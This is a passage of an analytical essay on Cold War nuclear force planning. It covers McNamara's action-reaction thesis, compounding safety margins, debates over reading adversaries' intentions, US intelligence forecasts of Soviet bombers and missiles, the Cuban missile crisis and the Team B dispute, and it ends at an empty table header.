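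Later in the same speech, in passages that Krepon quotes on Arms Control Wonk, McNamara said that "whatever be their intentions, whatever be our intentions," a buildup of nuclear forces on either side necessarily triggers a reaction on the other. He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and blamed it for the arms race. If he was right, both governments were following the capabilities rule. Each looked at what the other could do and ignored what it said it wanted, so the forces Washington built as insurance against the worst case became part of the threat that Moscow planned against. McNamara then endorsed a limited missile defense, officially against China.

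Whether the race worked this way is still disputed. Krepon thinks action and reaction were a regular part of the competition and were especially strong around 1970, when multiple-warhead missiles and missile defenses were both maturing. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, deny that the United States led any such cycle. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, in defense of American nuclear modernization, and found "virtually no empirical evidence" that other countries matched American restraint. Former defense official Franklin Miller told them that the United States had removed the multiple warheads from its land-based missiles and that Moscow had not followed. They also quote Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

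This is good evidence against "necessarily." If Soviet programs followed their own timetable, an American defense would not have changed q much, and the simple threshold would be the right test. But Trachtenberg and colleagues still think a rational adversary will naturally consider American forces, and they report cases where American action led to Soviet inaction and cases where American inaction led to Soviet action. On both their account and McNamara's, a planner has to judge how a particular adversary will respond to a particular weapon.

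That judgment is about intentions. Restraint may calm a neighbor that arms out of fear, but a neighbor that wants to expand may see it as an opportunity. Jervis acknowledged the second danger. Britain treated Hitler in the 1930s as having limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what its leaders believed about the causes of the First World War. Jervis thought the resulting policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it helped destroy Europe.

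### How caution accumulates

Planners who cannot determine how an adversary will behave often add a safety margin, and several people may each add one to the same plan without noticing the total margin.

Suppose that the number of weapons a country needs depends on five uncertain inputs: how many missiles the enemy has, how accurate they are, how often they work, how many warheads each carries and how much warning there will be. A careful analyst sets each input at its 90th percentile, so that there is only a 10% chance that the truth is worse. Each choice looks moderate, but if the inputs are independent, the chance that all five are at least that bad at once is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000.

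The effect on the final number can be large. Suppose five inputs are multiplied together, and each has a middle estimate of 1 and a 10% chance of exceeding 2. Setting all five at 2 gives a requirement of 32 times the middle estimate. If the inputs vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution, a standard choice for quantities that multiply, the true requirement has a 10% chance of exceeding only 4.7 times the middle estimate. It would exceed 32 times the middle estimate in about one case in 500, since a very high value of one input can offset a mild value of another. An analyst who meant to cover 90% of cases would therefore cover about 99.8%, with a requirement nearly seven times as large as necessary.

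In practice, inputs are rarely independent. If underestimating Soviet industry would also lead an analyst to underestimate the number, accuracy and reliability of Soviet missiles, bad values will tend to occur together. If all five inputs always move together, the chance that they all reach their bad values is back to one in ten. An analyst who knows of such a link has a good reason to use a larger margin.

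Sometimes a higher estimate of one capability goes with a lower estimate of another. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara gave a range for the future Soviet force of intercontinental missiles that went up to 1,100. He expected the high end if the Soviets emphasized quantity and concentrated on the SS-11, a simple, cheap missile too inaccurate to be of much use against American missile silos. He expected the low end if they emphasized quality and built more of the expensive SS-9. A planner who assumed both the highest number of missiles and mostly the better type would be preparing for a force that the memorandum did not predict under either policy.

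In 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy to double the requirement. If the staff had already used high values for Soviet forces in calculating it, the doubling added a second margin to the first. No one, including Kennedy, could tell from the final figure how much of it was evidence and how much was caution. A planner who wants a margin can start from most-likely estimates and add it once, at the end, where the people paying for it can see its size. This also helps with the security dilemma, because the adversary sees only the weapons and cannot know that some were added out of caution.

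### Can a state know enough about intentions to act on them?

All of this is of little use if nobody can estimate q. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states can do so. The disagreement is sharpest among realists, who think that states compete mainly because no higher authority protects them.

The well-known realist John Mearsheimer holds that states can never be certain of one another's intentions and therefore seek as much power as they can get. Rosato has defended the premise in the most detail. His 2015 brief considers and rejects the indirect ways a state might read another's intentions. He argues that a state that wants only security may still try to get it by eliminating a rival, and that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Large arms cuts would be informative, but great powers rarely make them because the cuts would leave them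 vulnerable. Buying only defensive weapons might also reassure others, but governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Past behavior is a guide only if the leader, goals and circumstances are all unchanged.

Future intentions are even harder to know, because a government that is sincere today may change its mind. Rosato concluded that if China's rise continued, it and the United States would compete fiercely, and neither could avoid competing. In a book on the same subject, he looked at pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He argued that even these states mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage.

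Much of this persuasively explains why certainty is out of reach, but it is harder to get from there to the claim that states must treat one another as threats. Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, pointed out in the 1990s that realists disagree about this step. Some assume that states always plan for the worst case merely because conflict is possible. Others think that states respond to how probable conflict is, and weigh it against other things they want, such as economic growth. States as the first group describes them follow minimax, while those the second group describes compare q with C/L, so an uncertain estimate can be good enough for them.

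States have at least sometimes acted on what other states will probably do rather than on everything they might do. After Hitler came to power, Jervis noted, Britain and France each felt safer when the other added to its arms. Neither had proof of what the other would want in twenty years, but each thought the other unlikely enough to become a threat that it welcomed the buildup. That would make no sense if possibility alone mattered.

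Charles Glaser is among the realists who think that states can use partial knowledge. He has long argued that competition is not always a state's safest policy, and that restraint can be the better choice when defending is easier than attacking, because a mistake about the other side then does less harm. He and three other scholars challenged Rosato directly in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), an exchange about whether great powers can discern intentions. The threshold test shows why the answer need not be the same for every decision. Suppose a government's best estimate is that q lies somewhere between 2% and 10%. Rosato would rightly call that government uncertain, but it still knows enough to buy a defense with a threshold of 0.2% and to refuse one with a threshold of 20%, provided that refusing does not itself raise q.

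A state may also be able to reduce the harm it would suffer from misjudging another state's intentions. Jervis suggested inspections, which give warning of coming danger, and dividing one large agreement into a series of small ones. If the other side cheats at any step, the loss is small, and its behavior at each step is some evidence of what it will do at the next.

David Edelstein studied what great powers do when a possible rival is still growing. According to Takshashila's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a review of his book, a state that acts at once may spend heavily on a threat that never appears, and lose the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. Edelstein found that a government begins to see a definite risk instead of a vague uncertainty when its view of the rising power's intentions changes, either because that power acts assertively or because it fails a diplomatic test set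 by others. The earlier numbers give a rough idea of when waiting is worthwhile. With a defense that costs 200 and a q of either 5% or 40%, learning the true q was worth 75. If waiting reveals it, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a 1,000-unit attack in the meantime is below about 7.5%.

Waiting is riskier if the rising power's behavior changes as it grows. In Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (August 2026), critics of an article that found continuity in China's intentions argued that even if Beijing's goals had stayed the same, it had become more active and more willing to take risks as its capabilities increased. They cited its clashes with neighbors. A government that measured q while China was weak and assumed q would not change would have responded too slowly.

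## Can capabilities be estimated without guessing at intentions?

Planners who distrust estimates of intentions usually rely on capabilities instead, assuming that analysts can measure these without judging what the adversary wants. This is roughly true for weapons that already exist. But planners who order a fleet or a missile defense need to know what the adversary will have by the time the new system is ready, and that depends on what the adversary chooses to build.

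American estimates of Soviet forces are a good test because U.S. intelligence agencies made them almost every year and historians now know the outcomes. The agencies forecast far too many long-range bombers and missiles in the 1950s, and far too few missiles in the 1960s. In both decades they had to make assumptions about why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons, and those assumptions account for much of the error.

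### Counting weapons and forecasting them

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, headed the Office of National Estimates for most of this period. His *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) distinguishes facts that somebody knows but the analyst does not from facts that nobody knows yet. Some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison heavy bombers the Soviet air force had, but Washington had to estimate the number. Nobody knew how many Blinders, a newer medium bomber, the Soviet air force would have in five years, because Soviet leaders might not have decided or might change their minds.

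Errors in counting could be fairly modest. Kent mentioned that analysts had recently raised their count of another heavy bomber, the Bear, by about 15%. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000, about a fifth higher. Garthoff recounts that the CIA pressed the US military services to justify their figures, which in many cases they could not do. The agencies then agreed that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct, a conclusion they could reach without a theory of Soviet aims.

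A forecast starts from the same kind of count. The analyst subtracts the weapons due for retirement, adds those under construction, and then adds whatever the government will order later. New orders make little difference at first because manufacturing is slow. In a 1958 estimate printed in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the agencies judged that the Soviets would need about two years to get from a finished bomber prototype to the first production aircraft, and another year to get the aircraft into units. Five years ahead, though, new orders may make up much of the force. The analyst can work out the most bombers the factories could produce, but how many the government will order depends on what it wants them for.

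In the same estimate, the agencies had no doubt that the Soviets could have five or six hundred heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1963, "should they desire" so many, but thought a force of two or three hundred was more likely. One of their reasons was that Soviet leaders did not seem to consider general war likely enough to justify a rapid buildup. The actual force never exceeded about 200, so the forecast that relied on a judgment about intentions was much closer than the estimate of what the Soviets could build.

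### The bomber gap

The scare over Soviet bombers began with a miscount at an air display in 1955. The Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand in several formations, and Western observers thought they had seen at least twenty. With the usual allowance for aircraft under repair, that implied as many as forty in service. According to the CIA, the ten were probably all the Bisons the Soviets had built by then.

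In a March 1956 estimate of Soviet "gross capabilities" for attacking the United States, the agencies credited the Soviets with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of the year, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears for mid-1959. A miscount of thirty aircraft cannot by itself explain a forecast of 700. The agencies explained in the foreword that the evidence was too fragmentary to support a forecast three years ahead, so they had also relied on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements." They assumed that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, would depend mainly on bombers to do it, and would therefore put substantial effort into building them. They warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what it did.

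The forecasts of tanker aircraft were even further off. Most Soviet bombers could not reach American targets and return without refueling in the air, so analysts assumed that Moscow would buy a large tanker fleet, as the United States had. In 1954 they expected up to 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refueling. The Soviets acquired about 70. Garthoff considers this mirror-imaging, or projecting American priorities onto Soviet planners.

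At first the CIA and the other agencies accepted the Air Force's bomber projections. By spring 1958, with the help of U-2 photographs, they had found only one factory making Bisons. It had made three or four a month at its peak the previous summer, and production had since virtually stopped. The agencies estimated that about 85 Bisons and 50 to 60 Bears had been built so far. The president's son, a White House aide, compared the old and new forecasts for a colleague. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows that the number of heavy bombers and tankers expected in 1960 had fallen from 400–600 to 100–200 in one year.

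### The missile gap

From 1954 until early 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December the agencies wrote that the first ten missiles would probably be in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and that the Soviets could have a hundred about a year after that and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. Garthoff takes this to mean up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four.

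The figure of 500 missiles was, strictly speaking, a statement about capability. The agencies wrote that the Soviets could produce missiles, finish launch sites and train crews at that rate. It became a forecast because they also believed that Moscow would build a "substantial" force, which they defined as 500, as rapidly as possible. They had probably misjudged the capability too. The missile, the SS-6, was twice the size of the American ICBMs, and its fuel could not be kept on board. It was so awkward to handle in the field that the Soviets chose to wait for its successor.

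By February 1960 the agencies openly acknowledged how much their forecast depended on Soviet aims. The foreword to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, calls their judgment of Soviet force goals the estimate's "critical feature." Working backward from the targets, the agencies calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers to be very confident of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites in mid-1961. Only a crash program could supply that many, and the agencies did not believe Soviet leaders would pay for one that was unlikely to give them decisive superiority. They therefore forecast 140 to 200.

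The intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy thought the number would be about 140. Those of the State Department and the Joint Staff expected closer to 200, because they believed Soviet planners would find the advantages worth the extra effort.

The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, mainly over what Moscow wanted. He believed the long-range Soviet objective was "decisive military superiority," and that Soviet leaders would not settle for deterrence. He also rated the Soviet missile more highly than the other agencies did, but a better missile would have meant that Moscow needed fewer. The agencies disagreed about the number of missiles even though, as he noted, they generally agreed that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capability to build the force he predicted.

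His forecast for mid-1961 was 185 missiles on launchers, within the majority's range. For mid-1963 he forecast 640, against the majority's 350 to 450, and for mid-1964 he forecast 880, when the majority would say only "at least 350." The disagreement about aims hardly affected the next year's figure but had a large effect on the figures three or four years ahead.

All the agencies' forecasts were far too high, though the Army's and Navy's were consistently the closest. The Air Force kept raising its forecasts, and in June 1961 it predicted up to 1,450 missiles by mid-1966. The Soviet force leveled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

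More evidence did not help much as long as analysts could interpret it in opposite ways. The Soviets almost stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took this as a sign of unsolved technical problems, but the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it.

The agencies had to wait for photographs to settle the question. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk, site of the country's only operational ICBM launchers. The first photographic satellites replaced the U-2 over the following winter. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where missile bases were likely, and had identified only five confirmed or possible bases.

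Western intelligence also had a spy on the Soviet General Staff, Oleg Penkovskiy, who said that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff. In November 1959 Khrushchev had claimed that a single factory produced more than 250 ICBMs in a year. Penkovskiy explained that Khrushchev wanted Western governments to plan as if the Soviet Union already had enormous military power. Khrushchev was lying about his capabilities, and that kind of lie works best on a government that plans on capabilities alone. This complicates one argument for the capabilities rule, which is that adversaries lie about their intentions.

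### Too few missiles

Satellites made it much easier to count the missiles the Soviets already had, but they could not show how many more the Soviets would decide to build. In October 1964 the agencies believed the Soviets had about 200 operational ICBM launchers and forecast 400 to 700 for mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, dissenting again, had predicted only 600 to 900.

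The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* states the assumption behind the forecast. The agencies did not believe that Moscow aimed to match the United States in numbers of missiles and bombers. They thought Soviet leaders had ruled this out because it would strain the economy, and because the United States would notice the buildup and match or outdo it. In March 1963, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* had similarly reported no evidence of an attempt "to outstrip or even match" American numbers. In 1964 the agencies added that 700 launchers would be likely only if the Soviets began rapidly deploying a new, small ICBM in about 1967. The Soviets did deploy one, the SS-11, and eventually had 1,030 launchers for it.

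Khrushchev lost power within a week of the 1964 estimate. He had kept military spending fairly stable by cutting conventional forces while building up nuclear ones, but his successors expanded both. The agencies may have understood Khrushchev reasonably well, but a forecast for 1970 had to cover whoever came after him. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* attributes the low forecasts to a failure to recognize what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

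A year later the agencies were more candid about their uncertainty. They had high confidence in their figures for the present and the next few years, but called those for five to ten years ahead "highly tentative," according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, the October 1965 estimate. If Soviet planners had not yet set clear goals for the 1970s, as the agencies said was possible, even a perfect spy could not have supplied the right figures.

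They still needed one, and assumed that Moscow would keep to "the concept of a deterrent force," so they forecast 500 to 1,000 ICBM launchers in 1975. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Navy thought 1,000 was too high, while the Air Force thought there would be at least that many. The actual number was 1,601, and it would probably have been higher without an arms control agreement. The agencies' high confidence in their near-term figures was not entirely justified either. They expected the force of 224 launchers to roughly double within two years, but it had nearly 700 by mid-1967.

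Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the estimators were so slow to expect parity. The United States was also mainly concerned with deterrence, yet it was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. He thinks they should have expected Soviet leaders to want spare missiles for safety, as the Americans did, and to want equal standing. If he is right, a little mirror-imaging would have helped in this case. The estimators may have understood the motive fairly well and still got the number wrong, because a government that wants a deterrent might settle for 300 missiles or insist on 1,300.

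By the end of the decade the agencies had changed the assumption. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces*, they described Moscow's aims as building a stronger deterrent and eventually overcoming the American lead. The agencies had needed to know these aims to predict the Soviet buildup. But by then the Soviets were about to pass the United States in ICBM launchers, so the agencies had learned the aims from the buildup itself. The underestimates also strengthened the case of the critics who formed Team B, an outside panel that challenged the CIA in 1976.

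### Forces aimed at Europe and Asia

While the agencies were overestimating the Soviet weapons that could reach America, they were underestimating shorter-range ones. From 1954 to early 1957 they expected the Soviet jet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it had more than twice that number.

They made the same mistake with medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In 1960 they estimated that Moscow needed 250 launchers and would stop building at that number in mid-1961. As they kept finding new sites under construction, they raised the expected total to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September and 550–650 in July 1962. In March 1963, with about 600 launchers finished and 75 more being built, they forecast 700–750, and the total reached 709.

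Garthoff attributes this more to the estimators' perspective than to poor information. They thought of Europe and Asia as "peripheral," but American and allied nuclear forces were stationed close to Soviet borders, and Soviet leaders wanted weapons to strike them. In October 1963 the agencies admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale." In an extract published by the State Department, they explained the Soviet posture partly by the concentration on Europe and Asia and partly by "an apparent lag in military thinking."

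| Date of forecast | Forecast | Assumption about Soviet aims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 heavy bombers in mid-1959 | Moscow would rely mainly on bombers to attack US nuclear forces | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | Moscow would build as fast as possible | 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 250 medium- and intermediate-range launchers from mid-1961 | Targets in Europe and Asia mattered less than those in America | 709 in mid-1964 |
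| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBM launchers in mid-1970 | Moscow wanted a deterrent and would not try to match US numbers | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 ICBM launchers in 1975 | Moscow would keep to a deterrent force | 1,601 |

A forecaster can avoid choosing one assumption by giving a range wide enough to cover several. In 1970 the agencies described three possible Soviet forces, with between 1,350 and 2,100 ICBM launchers. The eventual number, 1,601, fell within that range, but Garthoff judges the spread "so broad as to be of little use." A planner deciding whether to pay for a missile defense would want to know which end of the range was more likely, and the forecaster would have to consider Soviet aims again to answer.

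### Missiles in Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the strongest case in this record for the capabilities rule. That summer the Soviet Union sharply increased arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September US intelligence agencies unanimously estimated that Moscow was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack and probably would not base long-range missiles on the island. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the missile sites under construction.

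The estimators wrote that the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage from medium-range missiles in Cuba, but they discounted this capability on the basis of intent. They judged the move unlikely because it would depart from Soviet practice and involve far more risk than Moscow had accepted before.

Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, defended it in 1964 and denied that his analysts had ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought at most two or three of these should have made anyone stop and think, and none of them had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs taken that month had shown no missile sites and had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

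Without direct evidence, the analysts asked how Soviet leaders would weigh the risks. They looked at how cautious Moscow had been in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about Castro, and concluded that it would not take such a risk. Kent thought this reasoning was sound and that the estimate was wrong because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." He thought Khrushchev had blundered and may have taken American restraint over earlier setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos for weakness.

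This is a fair excuse for the analysts, but it shows why a planner should be wary of relying on them. They were right that putting missiles in Cuba was against Soviet interests, but the Soviet Union did it anyway. An estimate of intentions that assumes the adversary will act sensibly gives no protection if the adversary misjudges the situation.

Kent had considered listing the worst things Moscow could do and predicting that it might do them all. He rejected the idea because policymakers would either stop listening after a few false alarms or panic and do something drastic. This is a good argument against predicting the worst, but not against checking for it. Even a small chance of a nuclear missile base justified a reconnaissance flight, while invading Cuba in September, before anyone had seen a missile, would have required a much higher probability.

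The flights worked because missile sites are large and take weeks to build, so the U-2 could photograph them before the missiles were ready. Photographs were less useful when analysts could already see the forces and needed to know whether Moscow would use them. American analysts watched Soviet troops gather around Czechoslovakia in 1968, near Afghanistan in 1979, and around Poland in 1980 and again in 1981. They could not say beforehand that the troops would invade Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan but not Poland.

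## What was the Team B dispute about?

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, examine its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival assessment. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority over the United States and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. In its report, it criticized the intelligence agencies for spending too much effort on counting weapons and too little on asking what Soviet leaders wanted them for. People sometimes remember the dispute nearly the other way around, with Team B wanting to judge the Soviets by their capabilities and the CIA trusting too much in their good intentions.

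### How the exercise came about

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1974 that the United States had underestimated the Soviet missile force year after year. He compared the forecasts that defense secretaries had published in the 1960s with the missiles the Soviets later deployed. He was right about the errors, and they encouraged people who distrusted détente (the policy of easing tension with Moscow) and SALT (the talks on limiting nuclear arms).

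Several of these people sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work. On 8 August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter that criticized the latest estimate of Soviet strategic forces and proposed a "competitive analysis" of the same evidence. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had briefed Ford that morning. He thought the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit" but that the estimates could be improved, according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a set of notes on the official documents.

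William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, did not want a rival team. He suggested, with the agency heads' unanimous support, that the board examine the estimate then being written before deciding what else it needed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) reports that the board found weaknesses in that estimate too and asked again for a rival team in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed. When an official asked him to approve draft ground rules in May, Bush wrote "let her fly!!" on the note.

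The experiment had three panels. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives, which caused most of the controversy.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. The other members included the defense scholar William Van Cleave and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency. Paul Nitze, who had advised presidents on nuclear policy since the 1940s, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official, were advisers. The team explained in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organizers had "deliberately selected" analysts who took a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet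 aims were more ambitious than the estimates said. They had twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

According to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed on 18 August to produce a "lawyer's brief." They also agreed at that first meeting that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. A week later Pipes said, more cautiously, that the panel would reinterpret the evidence and, if it reached a different conclusion, argue for it as strongly as it could. A brief like this can be useful to a reader who also hears the other side, but it shows how good a case someone can make for a conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is.

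### The complaint about hard data

The agencies learned about Soviet forces mainly from satellites and listening devices. Human sources were scarce in such a closed society, and any of them might be passing on disinformation. Team B called what the satellites and listening devices collected "hard" data and thought it had distorted the agencies' work. Satellite photographs could show a missile silo but not why it was built. Team B complained that analysts had therefore written more about each type of Soviet missile than about why Moscow wanted such a force.

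"Facts of themselves are mute," Team B wrote, arguing that analysts cannot interpret an enemy's weapons without some idea of the enemy's objectives. Others can challenge that idea if the analyst states it, but an analyst who leaves it unstated will probably fall back on mirror-imaging, which Team B considered the main reason the estimates had gone wrong.

The argument is good, and it fits the missile forecasts of the 1960s, which depended on the belief that Moscow would be content with a modest deterrent. Team B had other examples. In 1969 the agencies began to treat the Soviet forces that could reach America separately from the "peripheral" ones aimed at Europe and Asia, explaining that the Pentagon did much the same in its own planning. The Soviets did not divide their forces this way. The agencies also repeatedly wrote that economic pressure would restrain Soviet arms programs, but Team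 B found no documents showing that civilian ministries seriously competed with the armed forces for money. In 1972 a treaty limited missile defenses, which the agencies had called potentially the most costly Soviet military program. The agencies apparently assumed that the savings would go to civilians, and did not ask whether they might pay for other weapons.

Team B wanted the agencies to combine hard data with "soft" evidence, such as Russian history, military doctrine and what Soviet leaders told their own officials. It also proposed that each estimate set out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence, the arguments for and against each one, and how likely each was. An annex by people who had not worked on the earlier forecasts would review how those forecasts had turned out. These are sensible proposals, and the first resembles Kehm's idea of giving enemy intentions a labeled paragraph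 of their own. Team B did not follow them in its own report, where it argued for a single interpretation throughout.

### Inferring aims from weapons

Team B complained about hard data but also relied on it heavily. It wrote that "the scope and vigor" of Soviet programs, together with Soviet doctrine, left little reasonable doubt that Moscow wanted as much superiority as it could get. It thought the Soviet Union and its allies were building up forces in Europe out of proportion to any plausible threat from NATO, and that the aim of "intimidation or conquest" better explained the buildup.

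A large force is evidence of aggressive aims only if a government with other aims would probably have built a smaller one. Garthoff tested this against the American buildup. The Soviets added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, which Team B and others regarded as extraordinary. The Americans had added 1,060 between 1963 and 1967. They then stopped adding missiles and began putting several warheads on each, and in 1980 they still had 9,200 warheads to the Soviets' 6,000. A Soviet analyst who reasoned like Team B would have concluded that Washington was preparing to win a nuclear war.

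Team B's evidence on hardening (strengthening buildings to survive a nuclear attack) has the same problem. American intelligence had found more than 700 hardened Soviet military facilities, about half of them used by senior commands. Team B called this clear evidence that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war and did not accept mutual deterrence. But a government that relies on deterrence also needs command posts that can survive a first strike, so that it can order retaliation.

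Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an analyst initially thinks Moscow is equally likely to want to win a nuclear war or only to deter one. A government that wants to win would almost certainly harden its command posts, say with a probability of 95%. If a government that wants only to deter would do so with a probability of 10%, discovering hardened posts raises the chance that Moscow wants to win from 50% to about 90%. If a government that wants only to deter would harden them with a probability of 80%, the chance rises only to about 54%.

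Team B's argument depended on the second figure being low. Team B thought it was low mainly because Western countries, which believed in deterrence, had hardened far less. This reasoning assumes that a Soviet government that believed in deterrence would have behaved like an American one, which is the mistake Team B accused the agencies of making.

Team B's treatment of the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, has a different problem, which is that part of its evidence for what the Soviets wanted was its own forecast of what they would build. The agencies disagreed about the aircraft's range, and about whether the Soviets meant it for attacks on the United States or only on Europe, China and ships. Team B pointed out that every Backfire seen so far could refuel in the air and so could reach America if the Soviets chose, which was a real capability in Smith's sense. It conceded that there was a case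 for the shorter-range role, because the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practiced little refueling, and kept the bombers at bases that suited other targets. But it expected them to build perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and thought that these, together with another new aircraft, the Fencer, would be too many for Europe and Asia alone.

Team B also had explanations for evidence against its view. It agreed that Soviet leaders had been cautious and had backed down in confrontations with the United States, but it attributed this to military weakness and expected it to end as they grew stronger. It treated their statements to domestic audiences as sincere, and any different statements to Westerners as attempts to influence foreign opinion. When relations with China broke down, the Soviets left their troops in Europe and built up a large new force in the Far East. Team B thought this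 proved that other countries' actions did not deflect Soviet planning, although the new force was plainly a reaction to China.

Some of these readings are reasonable on their own. Leaders often speak more frankly to their own officials than to foreigners, for example. But taken together, the readings meant that Moscow could have done very little to make Team B doubt its conclusion.

### When the evidence is missing

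American missile submarines were the hardest part of the US deterrent to attack, because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. Navies mostly detect submarines by sound. The Soviets were also researching ways to detect them by other traces, such as their wake or their effect on the earth's magnetic field. In 1975 the agencies concluded that the Soviets had "little potential" for solving the problem within ten years.

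Team B thought this far too confident. The Soviets had spent heavily on the research since the mid-1960s, so the panel found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and might soon deploy more.

This passage is more careful than critics suggest. They often cite it as proof that Team B treated a lack of evidence as evidence, but Team B wrote only that the Soviets could have such systems, and it asked for a thorough review of information that the Navy kept to itself. Until that review was done, it said, nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance, but the chance was not zero, though the agencies had not said that it was.

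The reasoning is still poor, because failing to find a system does not make a hidden one more likely. If the agencies would probably have noticed a working system, then seeing none is evidence that none exists. If the Soviets could easily have hidden one, seeing none reveals very little. A costly research program with no visible results may also simply have failed, an explanation Team B did not mention.

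Some members reasoned differently. On 8 September the panel discussed why the Soviets had apparently not developed low, fast missile flights that would cut American warning time. According to the CIA minutes, Wolfowitz said that concealing important capabilities was part of the Soviet philosophy. Jasper Welch, an Air Force general and fellow member, replied that the Soviets had little to gain by concealing this one. At the same meeting General John Vogt disagreed with Graham, who thought Moscow was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a side benefit. Vogt thought the Soviets would rather avoid war.

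### What the agencies disagreed about

Team B finished its report in early December 1976. On 21 December the agencies issued their own estimate of Soviet strategic forces, NIE 11-3/8-76, with unusually sharp dissents. The main text said that Soviet leaders hoped their nuclear forces would give them more freedom in foreign policy. The intelligence chiefs of the armed services went further and called the buildup part of a planned effort to achieve "a dominant position in the world." George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, who had briefed Team B, questioned whether the estimate was an adequate basis for averting global conflict.

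The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the other direction. It thought the Soviets were working hard to avoid falling behind American technology, and it doubted that they expected to gain enough over the next ten years to change their behavior much. The agencies also disagreed about nuclear war. The services believed that Moscow thought it possible to survive one with enough strength left to dominate the world afterward, and the State Department denied that this was a practical Soviet objective. All of them had access to much the same evidence about the weapons.

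In January 1977 the agencies completed a separate estimate of Soviet objectives. Bush, in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, told its readers that "very little hard evidence is available" on what the Soviets wanted their strategic forces to achieve. The estimate was meant to help them understand the argument rather than settle it, and it described two views without saying which agency held which. In one view, Soviet leaders thought they could attain decisive military superiority and expected to move closer to it within ten years. In the other, they took advantages where they could find them but worried about their backward economy, their quarrel with China and an American recovery. Both sides agreed that Soviet leaders were prudent and wanted to avoid nuclear war.

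This was close to the format Team B had recommended, but it did not say how likely each view was. An official deciding whether to pay for a new missile could learn why the experts disagreed, but would still have to choose between their views.

### How Team B's claims turned out

Garthoff, writing after the Cold War when most of the records were open, found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B's specific corrections all made the threat look larger.

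| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
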